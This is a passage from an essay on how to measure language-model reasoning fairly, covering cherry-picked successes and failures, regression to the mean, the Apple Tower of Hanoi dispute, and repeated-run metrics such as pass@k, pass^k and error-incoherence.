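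Each question was also run only once in 2022, which makes changes in the answers hard to interpret. One prompt put six frogs on a log, had two leave and three join, and asked for the new number. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The new version may have been worse at such sums, or both versions may have got them right some of the time. If a model's success rate on a question stays at 50%, two single runs have a 25% chance of going from right to wrong and the same chance of going from wrong to right. Eighty such questions would produce about 20 apparent declines and 20 apparent improvements with no change in the model.

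There is direct evidence that luck mattered. Alexander asked the 2022 version what happens when somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, and so did Davis and Marcus. Alexander got a clearly correct answer, while Davis and Marcus got one they marked as flawed. On another question, about a lawyer in a bathing suit, they got almost word for word the same answer as Alexander. Nobody can tell from one run whether the answer to a question will vary.

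Alexander had also described a cycle in which critics find trivial tasks that a new system fails, a bigger system masters those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus admitted to having a shtick and said that much of the work was also Davis's. He then offered to bet that, given a day with the still unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed.

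The two could agree on this because the bet was about searching for failures. If Marcus and Davis asked 300 questions in the day they had, they would find about nine failures in a model with a failure rate of 3%, and about 90 in a model with a rate of 30%. Either number could count as "lots". The two might have found something to bet on if they had named a source of 300 questions and each guessed how many GPT-4 would get wrong.

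Some critics disclose how they selected their examples. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described another set of results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". In one of them, GPT-3 produced the answer that a cow that died yesterday would be alive again in nine months. Davis also reported leaving out about ten correct answers to questions about another story. These disclosures let readers make a rough allowance for the selection, which they can't do with an isolated screenshot.

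### A viral failure run 530 times

In early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question about getting to a car wash 50 metres from home to wash a car: "Should I walk or drive?" The user had asked four AI systems, and all of them recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

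Unusually, Opper, a company that sells access to many models, followed it up with a proper count, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper asked each of the 53 models once, with a forced choice between "walk" and "drive", and 11 chose to drive. It then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave both answers.

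The overall success rate barely changed between the two tests, from 11 out of 53 (21%) to 106 out of 530 (20%), although Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse" on the second. But the results did change for the models that had done well or badly on the first test.

| Result on the first run | Models | First success rate | Success rate in ten fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 100% | 75% (82 of 110) |
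| Wrong | 42 | 0% | 6% (24 of 420) |
| All | 53 | 21% | 20% (106 of 530) |

The same regression to the mean occurs with models as well as items. Sonar was right once and then wrong ten times in a row. Its one correct answer was lucky, because it argued for driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution. GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right in six of its ten runs. Sharing only the first result for either model would have given the wrong impression of it.

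The fresh runs also showed that the failure was no fluke for most of these models. By hunting for failures, the Mastodon user had found a real weakness that standard tests had missed. But the question became famous because models failed it, so their 20% success rate on it is a poor guide to everyday reasoning. The question isn't especially easy for people either. When Opper had 10,000 people answer it in the same format, 71.5% chose to drive.

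Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) have since turned this kind of hunting into a method for making tests, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Each of their 1,145 questions hides an impossible premise, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. They gave each draft to a strong model. If the model saw the problem too easily, another program rewrote the question to hide the problem better, and they kept only questions that the model failed. The best of the 12 models they then tested avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time.

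Such a test can show which errors models share and, if interpreted carefully, which models are less prone to them. The comparison may be unfair to the model that screened the drafts and to its close relatives, since the test contains only questions that this model got wrong. The test can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues say they did not design it to. Similar caution applies to *Humanity's First Exam*, because Kelly and colleagues built its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong.

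### Rerolls and unshared failures

Selection for success works the same way, and AI Dungeon made it especially easy. Turner's puzzle about the French book got decent replies 30% of the time, so a few rerolls were usually enough to get one. At that rate, a user who rerolls every bad reply needs 33 attempts on average to fill a conversation with ten decent ones. The transcript then shows ten successes in a row. Without rerolls, that would happen about six times in a million.

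The 2020 LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that users could easily fool themselves in this way. Its title refers to the discovery that many published findings in psychology and other fields could not be reproduced. The post describes selection at several stages. Users retry a prompt or trim the dull end of a reply. They then share the interesting transcripts and forget the boring failures, which scientists call the file-drawer problem. Readers then upvote and repost the most interesting of the shared transcripts. Even if a user never retries a prompt, sharing and upvoting still select which transcripts people see.

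The writer Gwern replied that bad prompts and settings distort results much more than cherry-picking does. Cherry-picking might make one good sample in a hundred look typical, but a bad prompt could make a model that nearly always succeeds do so only once in billions of attempts. At temperature 0, for example, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, even if it would almost always be right at a higher temperature with a program choosing the best of several samples. Gwern also thought critics were even more eager to share bad samples than admirers were to share good ones.

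The car wash question supports Gwern on the size of the effect. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of it 20 times, with a distance of 100 metres, and every answer was wrong. When Jo gave the model a role and told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, 17 out of 20 answers were right. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the instructions to write out these four things were enough on their own to get 100 correct answers out of 100 from the next version of the model. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts meant for a commercial product, the model got 0 out of 20 right with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. Jo's results also contradict Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the models that failed all ten runs, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those models.

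Even so, bad prompting does not excuse cherry-picking. Anyone can try to improve on a prompt that a critic publishes, but readers cannot recover the failed attempts that an admirer leaves out. Searching for a good prompt also selects for success. Suppose that a tester tries ten prompts, runs each one ten times, and all ten have a true success rate of 50%. There is still an 85% chance that the best prompt will get at least seven out of ten right. That score mostly reflects luck, so the tester has to run the best prompt again to estimate its true success rate.

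One participant in the discussion was already marking every reroll, describing how often good replies appeared and including some failures. The participant doubted that this was enough, because telling readers that only 30% of the replies were correct affects them less than showing them the other 70%. AI Dungeon didn't save discarded replies. Another participant suggested a button for sharing a transcript with its settings and every rejected reply. This participant also said that generating many answers and choosing among them is a legitimate method if people use it consistently. The method then tests the model together with whoever chooses the answers.

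### Counting the attempts behind mathematical successes

The same problem also arises when models are used in research mathematics. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it, so mathematicians can accept a theorem without knowing about the failures. But anyone who wants to measure how reliably a model proves theorems needs to know how many attempts failed.

The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in January about the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Tao (2026) wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. He recommended a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. According to the database, the true success rate on these problems is one or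 two percent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Tao had also just called one solution perhaps the most unambiguous case yet of an AI solving an open problem. Both judgements can be right because, with more than 600 problems open, a rate of one or two percent gives roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for impressive results to appear in the news regularly.

AI companies have differed in how much they disclose, even from one announcement to the next. In February, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presented attempts at all ten problems in a public challenge and judged that at least five were probably correct. OpenAI had also thought problem 2 was solved, but changed its mind after experts looked at the proof. Readers could see every problem but not every attempt, because some of the proofs were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".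 In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution.

In October, OpenAI released another 372 results and this time reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) called this insanely impressive but noted that the rate was well below the 45% in an earlier announcement. The 372 results are 9.3% of the problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. A different choice of problems could by itself explain why the earlier rate was higher.

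*From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI system and human experts went through 700 Erdős conjectures marked as open and reported 13 results. The ratio of 13 to 700 is not a success rate for proving open conjectures, because some of the 13 were solutions that the system had found in existing papers, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open.

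A better approach is to choose the problems before anyone knows the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed a list of 68 open conjectures and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt and no human help. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

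Adamczewski and Bloom kept to their rules even when that meant excluding a success. Their software had charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, so its real budget was almost twice what they intended. With the extra money, the model disproved a conjecture from 1931, at a true cost of $405. They left this result out of the score because its cost was over the limit, and reported it separately.

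They also reported further attempts by GPT-6 Astra with other budgets and set-ups. Counting every attempt, it solved five conjectures at least once. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five, and in none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. Its success rate would be 70% if only the five solved conjectures were reported, but it is 7% across all 61.

Using a fixed list prevents selection by result, but it doesn't make the problems typical. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 open problems, and called the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of them concern the same kind of number set, so one new idea might solve several. The 3% score applies only to this list, and a random sample of the 652 would probably have given a higher score.

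### Whether claims about reasoning can be refuted

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if some observation could disprove it. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that recent claims that language models can reason and discover new science don't meet this standard, partly because published reports usually omit failed attempts. The reports also usually omit the conversation with the model, which might show that the scientists supplied the important ideas, and they don't say what the same people could have achieved without AI. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a discovery is new. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.

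Mossel proposes that researchers publish the training method, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model itself and the full transcript, which would make it possible to check where an idea came from. Testing consistency doesn't require all of this. Adamczewski and Bloom tested an unreleased model with secret training data, and their experiment could still have refuted a claim that the model solves at least a tenth of such problems. For that, they needed open problems, a fixed list and a full set of results. But a researcher could publish everything on Mossel's list for one successful project and never mention twenty that failed, unless "full transcript" covers those too.

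Mossel's worry about updates is harder to answer. Other people can check the proofs from *FrontierMath Erdős*, but they can't repeat the test if the developer no longer offers that version of the model. They then have to trust the count of failures, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the counting.

### Drawing the questions and keeping the count

The best way to avoid selecting for success or failure is to write down a sampling rule before the first run. The rule specifies a source of questions and a way of drawing from it that does not depend on how any model answers. For everyday reasoning, a tester might take every tenth question from a month of messages to a help desk. With the 1,000 items from the earlier example, a random sample of 200 would contain about seven failures. A tester who found seven could conclude that the overall failure rate was probably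 between 2% and 7%. That range includes the true rate of 3.45% but not the 36.5% from the hunted items.

The rule also has to specify when to stop. Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time, and each tester asks questions until the first failure, then reports one failure out of the total number of questions asked. The reported failure rates will average about 26%, because testers who meet an early failure report very high rates. This happens even if every tester reports every question, because each test ends only when the model fails. Testers can avoid this bias by fixing the number of questions in advance.

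The count should cover every attempt, including trial runs, rerolls and prompts that the tester gave up on. The published record from 2020 would be much more informative if Marcus and Davis had noted how many questions AI Dungeon answered well. A tester may leave out attempts cut short by technical problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom did when their equipment failed, but the reason for leaving an attempt out must have nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

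Searching for failures is still worthwhile because it finds weaknesses that nobody thought to sample. Testers can include a question found this way if they rerun it a fixed number of times and exclude the run that led to its discovery. For example, a critic might report that one of 400 questions produced an absurd answer, and that the model failed the same question in 6 of 20 new runs. The first figure shows how much searching it took to find the failure, and the second gives a rough failure rate for that question.

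## Making sure a failure is a failure of reasoning

Even when a question is chosen fairly, a model can be marked wrong for something that has little to do with reasoning. For example, the question may have two sensible meanings, or the tester's own answer may be wrong. Counting these failures will make a model that reasons well look inconsistent.

### Seven other causes of failure

| Cause | What goes wrong | Check |
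|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Different runs answer different readings of it | Have two people solve it separately, and reword it if they disagree about what it asks |
| Wrong answer key | The grader marks right answers as wrong | Solve the item again by another method, starting with items where several models agree against the key |
| Misread image | The model works correctly from wrong details | Replace the image with an accurate description in words |
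| Output limit | The answer stops before it is complete | Work out the length of a full answer beforehand, and look for answers that end at the limit |
| Missing tools | The model has to do by hand what a short program could do | Decide whether the claim covers tools, then run the items with and without them |
| Low reasoning effort | The model writes too little working before it answers | Rerun the items at the highest effort setting |
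| Unannounced update | The model changes partway through the test | Use a dated version, and repeat a fixed set of items at the start and end |

Some of these causes leave a recognisable pattern. If six of the 200 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score 97% and fail the same six items every time. An ambiguous question is more likely to give mixed results, because the model will read it as the tester intended in some runs but not in others.

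In Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Replacing an image with a written description can avoid these errors, but it can also make the question easier. If the description lists which coffee mugs have steam rising from them, the model only has to count the rest.

### Guessing what the tester wants

A prompt can also fail to convey the task. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argued that a prompt tests both whether the model can guess what the tester wants and whether it can do the task. People who make mistakes wrote much of the text that GPT-3 learned to predict, so if a prompt reads like the work of somebody bad at arithmetic, a wrong sum may be the best prediction.

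A mouse in a maze has a reason to show what it can do, because there is food at the end. A prompt gives a language model no comparable signal, so nost preferred to train a model briefly on the task and then test it. By this method BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did with solved examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, or its extra size had added very little. (The post is an unfinished draft, and its author no longer endorsed all of it by the time it appeared.)

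Scores that combine guessing the task with doing it also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a small model guesses the task correctly in 50% of runs, and does it correctly in 60% of those. Its success rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If the figures for a larger model are 90% and 70%, its success rate is 63%. The larger model's score is more than double the small model's, but its ability to do the task is only a sixth higher.

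Testers can reduce the guessing by tuning the prompt, but they use their own knowledge of the task to do so. Jo's successful instructions for the car wash question, for example, came from someone who already knew where the trap was. In nost's view, the test then measures a person and a machine together. A prompt that worked on every variation of a task would still show that the model can do the task, but not how well it would do without the person's help. A comparison is also unfair if testers spend longer on prompts for the new model than for the old one.

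Models have since become much better at guessing what people want, because developers now train them on instructions paired with good answers and on people's ratings of their replies. A plain question now normally gets an attempt at the right answer, so imitation of a dull human is no longer a very plausible explanation for a failure. But an instruction can still be unclear about, for example, how long the answer should be or whether a short method will do instead of the full result. Both ambiguities mattered in the best-known dispute about whether failures on puzzles are failures of reasoning.

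### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported tests of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team used four puzzles that can grow larger while their rules stay the same:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. There is one spare peg, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
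- **Checker Jumping.** A row of n red checkers swaps places with a row of n blue ones by sliding and jumping, with one empty space between them. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat takes n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

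Each model had 25 runs at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Accuracy fell to almost zero on every type of puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. The size at which this happened had little to do with the number of moves needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy hardly changed when Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it.

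Gary Marcus thought the results were "pretty devastating to LLMs". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he pointed out that Claude solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight, although a program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. He took the results as support for an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data but break down outside that range.

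Marcus also raised an objection to the paper: many people fail with eight disks too. He answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, so a machine shouldn't have the same excuse. Mirzadeh told him that the argument didn't depend on people being perfect, and pointed out that the models did no better when the prompt gave them the method. Mirzadeh's answer is better because it addresses how the models fail, not just how often.

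One reader commented under the article that nine disks had worked "fine", but only at off-peak times, and asked whether OpenAI had adjusted the model. Nobody can tell from such a report whether the model had changed, the service had reduced the model's effort at busy times, or the reader had been lucky.

### The replies

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It objected that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple team had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure.

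Another objection concerned the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a full list for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but a list for 13 disks takes 81,910. Models also cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen argued that long lists of moves test the ability to write out moves more than reasoning, so he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he did too few runs to give a precise success rate. He also quoted the Blocks World prompt as asking for a solution with the fewest moves, which is much harder to find than just any solution.

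The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, since a full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models had ended their answers early rather than being cut off.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models typically made their first wrong move early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This rules out answers that were correct until they were cut off, but a model could still have skipped the careful working and written a hasty list, which would also fit the drop in working that the team had observed.

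They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures, since one unlucky token can spoil a long list. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with normal sampling and none at temperature 0, so sampling had helped slightly.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that supplying a method for Checker Jumping didn't help, but this is weaker evidence. The method tells the solver to try every legal move and go back when stuck. The model still has to search for the solution, so this doesn't test whether it can follow known steps.

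### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested two of the objections on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per puzzle. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new prompt from the last position reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

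River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Puzzles with only five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest, because very few sequences of crossings solve them. The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and those puzzles had hidden a real ability. But it doesn't explain why the models in the Apple study failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

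*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that the output limit wasn't the main cause of failure. Models had 30,000 tokens for each Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and none of their answers ran out of tokens.

If the models weren't running out of room, they may have been making small errors that add up. In the simplest version of this idea, every move has the same chance of being right. Suppose a model solves 75% of puzzles with seven disks, which take 127 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves, so its success rate should then be 0.75 to the power 255/127, or 56%. Claude's success rate fell much further, to almost zero.

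Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits badly, and proposed a different formula. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. In their account, attention is always slightly off, the errors build up as the task gets longer, and a wrong token appears once the total passes a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

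success rate = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two formulas, with both set to give 75% at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up (q = 2) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 93% | Almost 100% | Nearly perfect |
| 7 | 127 | 75% | 75% | Below 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 56% | 29% | Almost zero |

The second formula comes closer to Claude's results, and a larger q makes the fall even steeper. A gradual build-up of errors can therefore cause a sudden collapse, even if there is no size at which the model stops understanding the puzzle.

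Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would fail. They also supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and count places from the right until reaching a 1. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula fitted the decline well. They concluded that the cause was accumulated noise and not a failure of reasoning.

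The Apple team could accept the measurements but reject the conclusion, because they count following a known method correctly as part of reasoning. The same experiments also showed inconsistency that noise doesn't explain. On ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were too erratic for the formula to fit, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made it use one method throughout, the formula fitted again.

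*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that prevents errors from building up by asking for one move at a time and taking repeated votes on each until one answer is far enough ahead. It completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake. This shows that a model can supply the individual moves, but the reliability comes from the voting. In a hypothetical case where each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, waiting for a lead of four votes would let through about one error in 96 million moves, so the whole puzzle would succeed about 99% of the time.

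More recent models still collapse, though the strongest do so later. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% overall, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. The study is weak evidence about reasoning because it repeats part of the original problem by counting an answer as a "collapse" if the model runs out of tokens or a program can't read the format. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, and a tester should check whether formatting caused this before blaming the models' logic.

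In a better design, the model gives the position after each move as well as the move itself. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and includes the best strategy in the prompt. A grader can then tell whether the model picked the wrong move or picked the right one and lost track of the position.

### Which excuses should count

Suppose a defender of the model can choose from the seven causes in the table, and each would seem to fit a given failure one time in five by coincidence. Then 79% of failures will seem to fit at least one cause. A defender who accepts all of these excuses can keep saying that the model reasons well whatever it gets wrong, which makes the claim as hard to refute as the one about prompts that nobody has tried yet.

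Checking only the failures for flawed questions also inflates the score. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 20 of the 100 are ambiguous. It got ten of those right and ten wrong. Removing only the ten failures raises its success rate to 70 out of 90, or 78%. Removing all 20 ambiguous questions gives the fair figure of 60 out of 80, or 75%.

An excuse should count only if it meets four conditions:

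1. The tester named the cause and the check for it before the first run.
2. The check covers right answers as well as wrong ones.
3. Removing the cause removes the failure in new runs.
4. The remedy doesn't do any of the reasoning that the item is meant to test.

The third condition needs a comparison group, because some failures will disappear on a second try anyway. If a model fails 40 items and somebody blames low reasoning effort, the tester can split the items at random, rerun 20 at the original setting and rerun the other 20 at the highest setting. If the model now passes 5 items in the first group and 15 in the second, low effort explains about 10 of the 20 failures in the second group. If it passes 5 in each group, the results don't support blaming low effort.

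Some causes of failure other than poor reasoning will be discovered only after the test, as the impossible River Crossing puzzles were. A tester should correct such a mistake, but apply the correction to every model and run a new test before claiming that the model has the ability. A proof that a puzzle has no solution is enough to exclude it without a rerun.

By these conditions, the output limit excuses failures with 13 or more disks in the Apple study, but not the collapse at eight, where Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to write only a few moves at a time. The models' success with short programs doesn't excuse the collapse either. It supports the claim that they know how to solve the puzzle, but the computer carries out the moves. Someone who says that a model "can reason" about the Tower of Hanoi therefore has to specify before the test whether the model must produce a correct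 method or carry out all 255 moves for eight disks itself.

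## Asking the same question many times

Suppose a tester draws 100 items fairly, removes the ambiguous ones and finds that a model answers 70% of the rest correctly. This average, like the 50% success rate in METR's time horizon, could come from a model that answers each item correctly in 70% of its runs, or from one that always solves 70% of the items and never solves the others. Only the first model is inconsistent, but a tester who runs each item once can't tell the two apart.

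### Scoring repeated runs

Two measures separate these models. The first is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. The second is pass^k, the probability that all k runs are correct, which Kelly and colleagues trace to work by Yao and colleagues in 2024. If a model's success rate on an item is p and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its items. The table compares the two models with a third, which has a success rate of 90% on half the items and 50% on the other half. All three have an average success rate of 70%.

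| Measure | Every item at 70% | Half at 90%, half at 50% | 70% always solved, 30% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| pass^4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| pass^10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

If the average success rate is a, pass^k lies between a^k and a. It is close to a^k when the items are about equally hard for the model, and close to a when the model either always or never solves each item. A reader can therefore compare pass^k with a to tell roughly which of these cases a model is closer to.

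The right measure depends on whether somebody checks the answers. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), distinguishes between agents that help people and agents that replace them. A moderately reliable coding assistant may be good enough because a programmer reviews its work, but a customer service agent is not good enough if it works alone and fails unpredictably 10% of the time.

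In practice the tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs were correct. The usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. Suppose that a model gets 7 out of 10 runs right and k is 4. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 35 of them contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^4 is 35/210, or 0.17. Only three runs were wrong, so any four must include a right answer, and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

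Using c/n as the value of p is simpler, but makes a model look more reliable than it is. For example, an item with a true success rate of 70% has a pass^4 of 0.24. If many testers each ran it four times and raised their observed success rate to the fourth power, their estimates would average 0.39, because those who got four right answers would report 1 and the others' low estimates wouldn't fully offset this. Estimates from the formula with C(c, k) would average 0.24, the true value.

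### Errors that recur and errors that scatter

Repeated runs also show whether a model's mistakes are the same each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard division from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's typical answer and the right one, so it affects every run. Variance is how much the runs scatter around the typical answer. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same errors on every run and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

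The simplest version scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and measures error as the squared distance from 1. For an item with success rate p, the average error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). At a success rate of 70%, the error of 0.30 is 0.09 bias² and 0.21 variance. Variance therefore makes up 70% of the error for the model that gets every item right 70% of the time, and none of it for the model that always or never solves each item. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks in much the same way, with a 1 or 0 for each automatic test that the model's code should pass.

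For multiple-choice questions, their main version works with probabilities:

error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right option, and f is the set of probabilities the model gives the options in one run. f̄ is a kind of average of f over the runs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

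This method takes into account which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose a question has four options and a model never picks the right one. If it always picks the same wrong option, all of its error is bias. If it picks among the three wrong options at random, some of the error is variance (a third, if the tester measures squared distances between probabilities). With right-or-wrong scoring, all of the error would be bias in both cases.

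Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question and found that this gave stable estimates. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In the science and general-knowledge tests, they put a different random set of solved examples before the question in each sample. Some of the scatter may therefore come from changes in the prompt, and repeating exactly the same prompt might produce less.

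Their main finding is that variance makes up more of the error when models reason for longer. They first sorted questions by the average length of the working, and errors were more scattered on questions with longer working. Question difficulty could cause both the longer working and the scatter, so they also compared runs on the same question, separating those with more working than usual from those with less. The longer runs still had substantially more scattered errors, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

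This doesn't show that longer working causes scatter. When Hägele and colleagues let the models do more working, error-incoherence fell, though this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. One explanation is that a run becomes long because the model has started down an unpromising path, in which case the length is a result of the problem rather than its cause.

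The results on model size are more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely, by itself, to remove incoherence, and that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

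Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model is more consistent. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.60, of which 0.15 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.10 is variance. The share doubles from 25% to 50%, but the variance itself falls by a third. The share rises because the error from recurring mistakes falls even faster, from 0.45 to 0.10. Whether this work is evidence that better models are less consistent depends on whether the variance itself went up or only its share.

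A Princeton University team similarly found that, when used as agents, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely.

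Some of these differences may have little to do with dependability. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel may do just as well as one that books the hotel first. A weak model can also look consistent because it keeps failing. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on every task, two runs of the same task will have the same outcome 82% of the time. If another model succeeds 60% of the time, its outcomes will match only 52% of the time, although most people would prefer it.

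The team also found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. The gap depends on k as well as on the model. For a model with a 70% success rate on every item, the gap is 42 percentage points when k is 2 and 97 points when k is 10. Two gaps are comparable only if the tests used the same k and the same tasks.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google released in November 2026, combines repeated runs with small changes to each question. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts in which models made elementary mistakes. They assembled 500 trial prompts and used them to identify 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a rule for rearranging symbols. They then wrote new questions, called seed prompts, for each ability.

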